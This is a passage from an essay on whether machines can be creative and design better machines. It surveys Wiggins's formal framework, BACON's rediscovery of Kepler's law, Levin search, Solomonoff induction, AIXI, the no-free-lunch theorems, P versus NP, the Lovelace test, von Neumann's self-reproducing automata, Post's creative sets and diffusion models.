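Boden had not clearly separated *R* from *T*. Wiggins illustrates the difference by comparing an expert organist, who can harmonise a tune in the style of Bach at first sight, with a student who struggles to do it. Both follow the same rules of harmony (*R*), but they use different techniques (*T*) to find a harmonisation that fits those rules.

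A small example shows how the parts work together. Suppose engineers have to connect four towns with cables. There are six pairs of towns, and each pair either has a cable or doesn't, so *U* contains 2⁶ = 64 networks. The engineers have always followed three rules, which make up *R*:

1. The network connects all four towns, directly or through one another.
2. No town has more than two cables.
3. There are no loops.

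Only 12 networks obey all three rules, and each is a chain running from one town to the next. Now the engineers add a requirement, *E*, that the network still connect every town if any one cable breaks. Ten of the 64 networks pass, but none of the chains do, because breaking any cable cuts a chain in two. No search of *C* will find anything of value. Wiggins calls this "conceptual uninspiration".

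They can escape by changing *R*. The candidates are now sets of rules, and a set is good if the space it defines contains something that *E* approves of. The engineers might start by dropping one rule at a time:

| Rule dropped | Networks allowed | Networks that survive a break |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| All towns connected | 34 | 0 |
| At most two cables per town | 16 | 0 |
| No loops | 15 | 3 |

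Dropping the rule against loops adds three rings, all of which survive a break. Like Kekulé, the engineers have replaced a chain with a ring. Transforming the space here is an ordinary search through sets of rules rather than networks. Wiggins shows that this holds in general, as long as some language can express the rules and a program can interpret them.

The engineers may also have to change *T*. If they always run each new cable from the last town to one that isn't yet connected, they will never close the ring, even after the rules allow it. Conversely, a strategy may accidentally produce something outside the accepted space, which Wiggins calls "aberration". He suggests revising the rules to include the result when it is valuable.

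Boden replies that exploration and transformation are still different, because only transformation changes the rules of the original space, even if fixed higher-level rules govern the change. Both of them can be right, since the difference matters to the people whose rules have changed but doesn't prevent a program from transforming a space.

The example makes transformation look easy because somebody had already written down the rule that was in the way. Boden notes that the rules of a real conceptual space are largely implicit, and people may not notice that they are following them. There are also far more than three sets of rules to consider. If a set can be any string of up to 100 binary digits, there are more than 10³⁰ of them, so a machine would need a good search algorithm. Wiggins doesn't supply one, and he deliberately leaves aside how to judge value. He gives an exact description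 of what a creative system does, but nobody could build an inventor from it without first finding a good *T* and *E*.

### Four things "formalised" can mean

Someone who says that creativity has been, or never will be, fully formalised may have any of these in mind:

1. A definition that states exactly what makes something creative.
2. A test for creative products or the programs that make them. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposes formal criteria for judging a program's creativity, which anyone with the relevant information about the program can apply precisely.
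3. A rule for being creative that people can state. BACON had one for finding scientific laws. It looked for a constant or a straight-line relationship between two quantities, and if that failed, it tried ratios and products.
4. A program that does creative work even though nobody can state the rule it follows.

People can have one of these without the others. Psychologists test for creativity without defining it, and a perfect definition wouldn't help anyone invent a better battery. A neural network can do something its makers can't explain.

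Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine whose program lets it design a better machine, but nobody has to be able to explain how it does so. Human engineers can't fully explain where their ideas come from either.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim Kant rejects. It may be true that nobody will ever state a rule for having good ideas, the way a teacher can state the rule for long division. A critic could answer that any program is a rule, however long and obscure. But if "rule" includes every program, the claim that no rule can produce creative work assumes that no program can.

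The program needs some way to tell good designs from bad ones. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, says it is relatively easy to get a program to transform its own rules, but hard to state our values clearly enough for it to judge the results. Karl Sims's graphics program bred new images from old ones, but a person had to choose which ones to breed from, because Sims couldn't say what made one image better than another. Where the criteria are clearer, as in finding leaks in oil pipelines, a program can apply them itself.

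Designing computers is more like finding leaks than making art, at least when the goal is a faster chip, because speed is easy to measure. General intelligence is much harder to measure, as the faults in existing benchmarks show. If machines improved whatever was easy to measure, they might not become better designers. This seems a more serious obstacle than the lack of a definition of creativity.

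### Does a machine lack the ability, or only the credit?

In *Attributing Creativity*, Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that a product isn't creative unless an agent made it in the right kind of way. They point out that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we don't praise people for things they weren't responsible for. If someone asks why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative, the answer will probably mention how he dripped and threw the paint. Paul and Stokes don't regard any of their arguments as conclusive on its own.

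They seem to be right about how many people use the word. Suppose a walker finds a striking arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative. If she learns that the wind and waves put them there, she will probably take the word back, even though the stones are just as striking as before. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, say much the same about pictures made by a program. People who learn their origin may refuse to call the program creative but still find the pictures arresting or soothing.

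On this view, a machine doesn't deserve credit for what it makes, though Paul and Stokes accept that programs have already produced new and valuable things. Making something valuable doesn't require an agent. Evolution produced the human brain, but by their standard it wasn't being creative, because it has no purposes and deserves no praise.

Gaut's version of the agency view also requires "flair", by which he means that creative people act with a purpose, understand their field, judge when a rule applies and evaluate their work as they go along. Some of these traits affect the product. For example, an engineer or machine that can't tell when to abandon a bad design will waste years on it.

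A program can evaluate its work without being an agent in the sense that earns praise. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate how likely they were to lead to a win. These estimates helped it choose better moves. If machines couldn't evaluate their work, Gaut's conditions would give a reason to expect worse designs from them.

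## Is there a general procedure for solving problems creatively?

Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton all claimed to have a step-by-step method for discovering new truths. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea was losing support by the middle of the nineteenth century. AI researchers revived it in the 1950s, when computers let them test such methods. Some of their programs have rediscovered scientific laws. Theorists have also proved that a general procedure exists for any problem whose solutions a program can check, although it is far too slow to use.

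### Creative thinking as search

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon argued in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959) that creative thinking is a kind of ordinary problem solving. Creative people work on vaguer problems than usual and persist with them longer, but they don't use any special mental process.

In this theory, solving a problem is a search. The solver has a starting point, a goal and a set of allowed moves. In mathematics, for example, the starting point is a set of axioms, the goal is a theorem, and the moves are the rules of proof. There are usually far too many sequences of moves to try them all, so people use heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves but sometimes fail. As a student, Newell had learned about heuristics from the mathematician George Polya, as Simon recalls in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997).

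Simon used the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 10²⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. But if the lock is worn and each dial clicks faintly at the right setting, he can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts. A good heuristic is like the click because it lets the solver detect progress before reaching the goal.

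In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper denied that discovery has a logic. He argued that philosophers can analyse how scientists test a theory, but that how someone thinks of it is a question for psychologists. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), Simon replied that finding a pattern in data is a different task from showing that the pattern will continue. Nobody can guarantee that a pattern will continue, but some methods find patterns faster than others.

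The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) that no mechanical rule can lead from data to theories, because theories use concepts that don't appear in the data. The concept of an atom, for example, doesn't appear in a table of chemical weights.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Simon and his colleagues tested their theory with BACON, the family of programs that rediscovered Kepler's third law. When BACON found no constant or straight-line relationship, it tried products and ratios. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) describes the heuristic it used to choose between them. If one quantity rose as another fell, BACON multiplied them, and if they rose together, it divided one by the other. It then treated the result as a new quantity and applied the same rules to it.

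The version called BACON.3 started with each planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance. It also had the planet's position on various days, as an angle at the Sun between the planet and a fixed star. It then worked roughly as follows:

1. Each planet's angle grows in a straight line with time, so BACON records the slope, *s*, in degrees per day. The Earth covers 360 degrees in about 365 days, so its slope is 0.986.
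2. From Mercury to Saturn, *D* rises and *s* falls, so BACON multiplies them. The product, *Ds*, is not constant.
3. *D* rises and *Ds* falls, so BACON multiplies those. *D*²*s* is not constant either.
4. *Ds* falls and *D*²*s* rises, so BACON multiplies those. *D*³*s*² is almost the same for every planet, and BACON reports a law.

| Planet | *D* | *s* | *Ds* | *D*²*s* | *D*³*s*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
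| Mercury | 0.387 | 4.091 | 1.583 | 0.613 | 0.970 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 1.600 | 1.158 | 0.839 | 0.972 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 0.524 | 0.799 | 1.217 | 0.972 |
| Jupiter | 5.199 | 0.0831 | 0.432 | 2.246 | 0.970 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 0.0335 | 0.320 | 3.048 | 0.974 |

The distances and slopes come from the BACON team's book, as reprinted in Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery*, with an extra digit in the slopes of Jupiter and Saturn. The last column varies by less than half a per cent, within the error the programmers allowed. A planet's year, *P*, is 360/*s* days, so if *D*³*s*² is constant, *D*³/*P*² is constant too, which is Kepler's third law.

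BACON also partly answers Hempel. In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Black studied what happens when liquids at different temperatures mix. Mercury is much heavier than water, but a litre of it changes the temperature of the mixture less than a litre of water does. When BACON analyses data like Black's, it finds that its formula needs a different number for each substance, which Black called the specific heat. BACON therefore arrives at a concept that wasn't in its data, but it can only calculate such concepts from measurements, so it has no way to arrive at the idea that matter consists of atoms.

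### Did people do the hard part?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected, in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), that BACON's programmers had already made the important choices by giving it a tidy table containing only the right quantities. Kepler had to work out that distance and period were the quantities to compare, while also trying to fit the planets' orbits to regular solids and musical scales. Chalmers and his colleagues doubted that he would have needed years if someone had handed him the table and told him to look for a formula.

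Other successes of BACON have the same weakness. BACON.4 found the law for how light bends when it enters water, which relates the sines of two angles, but Heeffer points out that the programmers gave it the sines instead of the angles. An early version, BACON.1, found Kepler's law from three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The formula *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10 fits these planets equally well, though it gives a slightly negative period for the real Mercury.

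Simon's best evidence came from an experiment in which he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they were. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. This supports Simon's claim that getting from the table to the law takes only ordinary problem solving. It also supports his critics, because if more than a quarter of a small group could find the law once they had the right two columns, that step was probably not what made Kepler's achievement rare.

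Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledged that BACON covers only part of discovery, since scientists also have to gather data, invent instruments and form theories that explain the laws. In their later book, the BACON team guessed that finding laws in data takes up between 1% and 10% of a scientist's time.

They did claim that Kepler found his third law purely by generalising from data, which Heeffer disputes. Kepler had the data he needed for 17 years before he thought of the law on 8 March 1618. He rejected it after a mistake in his calculations, then came back to it on 15 May. He believed that God had designed the universe using geometry and musical harmony, so he tried out proportions from those fields and compared them with the observations. Heeffer nevertheless agrees with Simon that discovery is a kind of search, and thinks that Kepler searched among hypotheses and used the data to reject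 them.

If so, choosing the right quantities could also be part of the search, like changing the rules in Wiggins's framework, but BACON has no heuristics for making that choice.

### Levin's universal search

BACON searches among formulas of a few simple kinds. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that searches through all possible programs. It works on any problem for which a program can check a proposed solution. For example, it is hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 62,615,533, but checking the answer 7,907 and 7,919 takes one multiplication.

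Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the method as follows:

1. Run every program in parallel. A program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves its share.
2. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it solves the problem.
3. Stop at the first correct solution.

(The programming language has to ensure that no program is the beginning of another, or the shares would add up to more than the whole.)

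Suppose that some program of *l* bits would solve the problem in time *t*, including the time to check its answer. Levin search then finds a solution in a total time of at most

2ˡ × *t*

Nobody has to know which program it is. The factor 2ˡ also doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the best program for factorising numbers is 500 bits long, the factor is 2⁵⁰⁰ whether the number has eight digits or eight million.

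The factor grows very quickly with the length of the program, however. The table shows the maximum time for a program that would take one second on its own:

| Length of program | Levin's factor | Maximum search time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | About 1 billion | 34 years |
| 40 bits | About 1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 60 bits | About 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years |
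| 800 bits | About 10²⁴¹ | 10²³³ years |

A typed character usually takes 8 bits, so 800 bits is a program of 100 characters. A computer a million times faster could handle programs 20 bits, or two and a half characters, longer in the same time.

Programmers can do better by choosing a language in which useful programs are short, or by reusing parts of earlier solutions. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which does this, learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle for any number of discs. But the people who choose the language then supply part of the solution, as BACON's programmers did.

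Hutter found a method that avoids Levin's enormous factor. It searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time, and runs the fastest one it has found so far. For large enough problems, it takes little more than five times as long as the best such program. However, finding the proof adds a fixed amount of time, which is exponential in the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate comes to more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

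A general procedure can therefore solve problems creatively, if "general procedure" includes any method that eventually succeeds and a program can recognise a solution. This is a weak result, because trying every possible answer in order would also eventually succeed. Levin's method improves on that by taking advantage of any short, fast program that solves the problem. But it requires an exact problem, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that creative people typically work on vague ones. Hutter says that his own theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

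### Short programs as explanations

Scientists often don't know what answer they are looking for, and have to find the best explanation of their data. One way to define "best explanation" exactly is to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern that would shorten the description.

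No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program a million bits long could. A programmer could add a few lines that search through all possible strings and print the first one with a complexity of more than a billion bits. But the whole program would be much shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity couldn't be that high.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a method of prediction. The method gives every program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits. It then predicts each possible continuation in proportion to the total weight of the programs that produce it. For example, if the data are "01" repeated 50 times, one matching program prints "01" forever, and another prints it 50 times and then switches to 1s. If the second program is 15 bits longer,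 its weight is about 33,000 times smaller, so the method strongly predicts that the pattern will continue.

Solomonoff proved that if a program produces the data, his method's total error stays finite even over an endless sequence. But nobody can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print more.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with planning to define AIXI, an ideal agent that learns to get as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its definition in one line:

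*a*ₖ := arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*: *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The brackets after "max" and Σ show what each ranges over. The symbols mean:

- *k* is the present step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life.
- *a*ₖ is the agent's action at step *k*. The environment responds with an observation, *o*ₖ, and a reward, *r*ₖ, which is a number.
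- *q* is a program that might describe the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, which runs *q* on the agent's actions to produce observations and rewards.
- The last Σ adds up the weights, 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), of all the programs that would produce a given history.
- [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] is the total reward from now on.
- Each of the other Σs adds up over everything the environment might do at one step, and each "max" picks the agent's best response.
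- "arg max" picks the action that gives the highest total, and := means "is defined as".

The calculation is short at the last step because there is no future to plan for. Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers, and only two programs fit its experience. Under a 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing. Under a 12-bit program, the left lever gives nothing and the right one gives a reward of 3. The left lever scores 1 × 2⁻¹⁰, or 4/4,096, and the right one scores 3 × 2⁻¹², or 3/4,096, so AIXI pulls the left lever. It would pull the right one if that lever's reward were 5 instead of 3.

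AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all the environments a program could produce, weighted in this way. Hutter expects it to be highly creative, because creative people are often more successful, but he adds that nobody has yet formalised or proved this.

AIXI is also not computable. A program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but it can't tell when that has happened. Hutter describes a simplified version that learned noughts and crosses, a small poker game and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. This was an achievement, but these games are much simpler than designing a processor.

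AIXI's behaviour also depends on which universal machine defines the length of a program. Switching machines changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two machines. But that amount can be large, and an agent acts on its beliefs before it has much evidence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that with a badly chosen machine, AIXI may stick to a foolish routine for ever, because its prior makes it almost certain that trying anything else would end all its rewards. Being optimal on average therefore doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour, which also requires a well-chosen machine.

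### Creativity as progress in compression

AIXI also needs someone to decide what earns a reward. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, suggests a way for an agent to choose its own problems. The agent stores everything it experiences and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. Each time it finds one, its reward is the number of bits saved. If a new rule reduces its records from a million bits to 900,000, it gets a reward of 100,000.

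An agent with this reward soon gets bored in a dark room, because it can already describe complete darkness in a few bits. Random noise on a screen also bores it, because it can never compress the noise. It looks for things that seem irregular at first but turn out to have a pattern. Schmidhuber's example of a great discovery is Newton's law of gravity, which fits into a few lines of code and shortens the description of every falling apple. He uses the same principle to explain art, music and jokes.

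This is a good account of why scientists find some questions more interesting than others. Simon had also described discovering a law as finding a more compact description of data. As an account of creativity, though, Schmidhuber's theory leaves out much of what makes an invention valuable. An agent could earn endless rewards by learning the patterns in old railway timetables. Schmidhuber assumes that understanding the past better can only help with practical goals, but he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. An agent with limited time might well spend it on the timetables. He also says his framework specifies what a creative system should aim at, not how to achieve it.

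### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorems seem to rule out any general method that is better than guessing.

Suppose an engineer has four designs, each of which either works or doesn't. There are 16 possible combinations of outcomes. If all 16 are equally likely, the first design she tests will work in 8 of them, whichever she picks. If it fails, the next will work in 4 of the remaining 8, again whichever she picks. She learns nothing about the untested designs from each result, so no order of testing is better than any other.

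The AI researcher François Chollet appealed to this result in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), where he argued that general intelligence doesn't exist and that all intelligence specialises in particular problems. But the theorem applies equally to people, who have still improved computers a great deal. Engineers learn from failed designs because similar designs tend to behave similarly. That isn't so in nearly all possible problems, but engineers hardly ever face such problems. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are better than people at designing machines in this universe, even if they are worse at problems that never arise.

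The theorem shows that every successful search method relies on some assumption about the problems it solves. Levin and Solomonoff assume that short programs are more likely to be useful than long ones.

### Finding a solution and checking one

The most famous open question in computer science is whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists think that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved this.

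A standard example is 3-SAT. The task is to set on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings. A computer can check any setting almost instantly, but every known method of finding one that satisfies every rule can take far too long when there are many switches.

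If P equals NP, some program solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. Levin search would then also find a solution in polynomial time whenever one exists, because the factor 2ˡ doesn't grow with the number of switches. Computer scientists may therefore already have a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP without knowing it, though the factor would probably still make it useless in practice.

If P and NP are different, no program can quickly solve every large case of these problems. That would limit any superintelligence, but it gives people no advantage over machines, since nobody has shown that people can solve the hard cases either. The limit also concerns the worst case. Programs already solve many industrial 3-SAT problems with huge numbers of switches, because their structure makes them easier.

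A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, may have been refuted in October 2026. It says that in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as *c*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of switches and *c* is some fixed number greater than 1. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a method whose running time grows more slowly. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a proof-checking program had verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that would still refute the hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review. Even if the result is right, the new method doesn't run in polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains an open question.

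### Trained networks as a guide to the search

Today's most successful systems combine a trained network, which suggests solutions, with a search and an automatic check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Hutter co-wrote, relates these systems to the universal methods. It points out that simply giving a blind search more computing power fails on almost every problem of realistic size, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more selectively.

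Training a network to predict text also trains it to compress text, because a code can use fewer bits for characters to which the network assigns a high probability. We can therefore compare a network with Levin search. Suppose the solution to a problem is a program of 100 characters. Levin search treats it as 800 bits, which is far too long to find by search. But suppose a network writes programs one character at a time, and gives each correct character a probability of 87%. Its chance of writing the whole program correctly is 0.87¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million. In the network's code, the program is only about 20 bits long, and a million attempts will probably find it. If checking each attempt takes a second, a thousand computers could do the work in under 20 minutes.

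The network's advantage depends on how similar the solution is to its training data. If the average probability drops to 50%, the program is 100 bits long in the network's code, and the search would need about 10³⁰ attempts. A network trained on human writing will presumably find solutions that resemble human ideas much more easily than strange ones. Levin search has no such bias and will find a strange solution as quickly as an ordinary one of the same length and speed, but this doesn't help when both take longer than the age of the universe.

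A system can sometimes reach an unfamiliar solution in small steps. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and builds on the versions that score best. This works only if partial progress raises the score.

Genewein and colleagues see some reason to expect the current approach to go a long way, because a large network with planning added looks like a rough approximation to AIXI, but they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI gets its reward from outside. These systems likewise need a goal and a reliable way to tell whether they have reached it, and such a test is hard to find when the goal is greater general intelligence.

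## Can a program produce something its makers did not put in?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace raised the classic doubt about whether machines can invent. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In the last of the long notes she published on it, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

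Lovelace thought people had to know the series of steps, but she didn't expect them to know the results in advance. In the same notes, she mentions about 295 numbers that astronomers used to describe the Moon's motion. Astronomers' calculations disagreed about whether 14 of them were positive or negative, and only 101 matched exactly. She thought the engine would eliminate errors of calculation like these.

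In programs that learn, engineers specify only the learning procedure, and the learning produces the other steps. Lovelace's remark still applies to that procedure, but it no longer implies that somebody thought of everything the finished program does.

Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

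*Thinking Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2020) argues that surprising results are not the same as creativity. That objection is fair, since a bug can also surprise a program's author. But Turing's remark about consequences doesn't depend on surprise. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can always force a win, yet nobody knows the answer.

### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord wanted a stricter standard than surprise, and thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to use tricks. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), proposed a replacement. An artificial system A, designed by a person H, passes the Lovelace test if and only if:

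1. A produces some output, *o*.
2. A did not produce *o* through a fluke hardware error, but through processes that it can repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced *o*.

The third condition stops a program from getting credit for its programmer's ideas. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. They could explain its stories by pointing to the plots and phrases they had given it, so it did not meet this condition.

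Whether a trained network passes depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can save the network's weights, its input and any random numbers it used, and then replay every multiplication. If a replay counts, the network fails, but so does any program whose steps someone can record. If an explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, large language models pass easily, because engineers usually can't explain even a dull sentence that way.

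Neither reading makes the test a good measure of creativity. If explanations have to be short, a network also passes when it makes a baffling mistake. And if researchers later worked out how a network had found a clever proof, the proof would stop counting as creative, even though it hadn't changed. People don't treat human inventors this way, and would still credit Kekulé with the benzene ring if a historian discovered exactly how he arrived at it.

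Good's chain of designers doesn't need the third condition either, since explaining a design doesn't make it work any worse.

### The information argument

Lovelace's objection also has a mathematical version, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints something. Suppose a program *p* runs on an input *i*, makes no random choices, and prints *x*. Then

*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*i*) + *c*

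where *K* is the complexity of each item. The proof is short. One way to print *x* is to generate *p* and *i* and run one on the other, and *c* is the length of the instructions for doing that, which are the same for every program. So the output never contains more information than the program and its input, apart from a small constant. It seems to follow that whatever comes out of a computer, somebody must have put in.

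The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for how long the program has to run. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof for about 350 years before Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s. But a short program could check every possible proof from the standard axioms of set theory, shortest first, and print the first that proves the theorem. If those axioms are enough, as mathematicians generally believe, the printed proof has a complexity of perhaps a few thousand characters, however many pages it fills. By this measure, anyone who knew the axioms and the question already had nearly all the information in the proof, but not the proof itself, which the short program would take far longer than the age of the universe to find.

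In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does account for time. The *logical depth* of an object is roughly how long the shortest programs that produce it take to run. A row of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program just contains the results. A proof that can only be found by a long search is deep. Depth seems closer than complexity to what makes an invention valuable, since it measures the work the invention saves other people.

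The inequality also applies only to programs that don't use randomness, and it counts the input as part of what went in. A program that prints the results of random coin tosses adds about one bit of complexity per toss. A program connected to a telescope can take in information its programmers never had. A language model's weights store a great deal of information from books that none of its engineers have read.

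The argument also applies to a chain of machines in which each machine designs the next, with no data or randomness from outside. Anyone could specify the thousandth machine by saying "run the first one and wait for the thousandth". Writing the number 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so the thousandth machine could be only slightly more complex than the first. If better designers always needed more information, such a chain would soon stall.

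But a better design can be shorter or faster than the one it replaces, and Levin's search and AIXI show that a very short description can specify a very capable system if running time doesn't matter. Real machines could also test their designs and learn from the results. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that a self-improving machine would need contact with the world, especially for knowledge that calculation can't supply.

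### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar worry about machines that build machines. It seems a builder must contain a full plan of whatever it builds, plus the equipment to carry out the plan, so each generation should be simpler than the last. A factory robot, for example, is usually more complicated than the parts it makes. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over time some of their descendants have become more complicated.

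In lectures from the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966, von Neumann described an automaton with three main parts and a tape:

- The constructor reads a description on the tape and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and attaches the new tape to the new machine.

If the tape describes these three parts, the automaton makes a working copy of itself, including the tape. If the tape also describes an extra part, *F*, the offspring has a part that its parent lacked and can pass it on. A random change to the tape can also be inherited. Biologists later found that cells also use DNA both as instructions to carry out and as a text to copy.

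Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, but that above it construction can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable. He admitted he had no exact definition of complexity. In his 1950 paper, Turing similarly compared minds to atomic piles. He wrote that most minds, given an idea, produce less than one in return, but a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to produce a whole theory in this way, but didn't claim to know.

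Von Neumann's design answers the objection that a machine can't *build* anything more complicated than itself, but it doesn't explain where the description of *F* comes from. Evolution gets its descriptions from random changes, nearly all of them useless or harmful, and keeps the few that help. In Good's argument, the machine has to find a useful *F* much faster than evolution would.

### Post's creative sets

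In 1944 Emil Post gave "creative" an exact meaning in mathematics. A set of whole numbers is creative if it meets two conditions:

1. A program can list all its members.
2. There is a computable function that beats every attempt to list the *non*-members. Given any program that prints only non-members, the function produces another non-member that the program will never print.

For example, suppose someone numbers all the programs that print whole numbers. Let *C* contain the number of every program that eventually prints its own number. A program can list *C* by running all the programs in parallel and adding each one's number to the list when it prints that number.

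Suppose that program 57 prints only numbers that are not in *C*. It can never print 57, because printing its own number would put 57 in *C*. So 57 is not in *C*, yet it is missing from the program's list. Someone could write a new program that prints 57 first and then everything program 57 prints. But the new program has a number too, perhaps 902, and by the same reasoning 902 is missing from the new list.

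Arithmetic is similar, because Gödel's construction takes any sound formal system and produces a truth that the system cannot prove. Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". Mathematicians will always have to go beyond any fixed set of rules.

But the second condition in his own definition requires that a program be able to find the missing element. The function in the example does almost nothing, since it takes the number 57 and returns 57. A program can apply it repeatedly and get a new number every time. If always being able to go beyond a given list is a kind of creativity, then machines have it.

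The function needs a list with no mistakes. If program 57 printed some members of *C*, 57 might be on its list, and no program can check every list for such mistakes. People have the same difficulty, as Lucas found when he needed to know that a formal system was consistent. The numbers the function finds are also dull. Mathematicians want new axioms that settle questions they care about, and Post's definition doesn't help them choose those axioms.

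### Do trained networks only recombine their data?

A modern version of Lovelace's objection is that a network has no ideas of its own and merely rearranges the human writing and drawings in its training data. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly how this rearranging happens in one kind of image generator.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, engineers add noise to each picture in stages until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

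Oddly, a network that learned this task perfectly would never produce anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with the formula for the ideal correction to a noisy picture *x*:

*s*(*x*) = 1/(1 − *a*) × Σ *W*(*y* | *x*) (√*a* *y* − *x*)

The sum runs over all the training pictures, *y*. The number *a* is close to 0 when there is only noise and close to 1 when there is almost none. *W*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *x* is a noisy version of *y*. Each training picture therefore pulls *x* towards a faded version of itself, and the most likely one pulls hardest. As *x* moves closer to one picture, that picture becomes more likely and its pull increases, until *x* is an exact copy of it.

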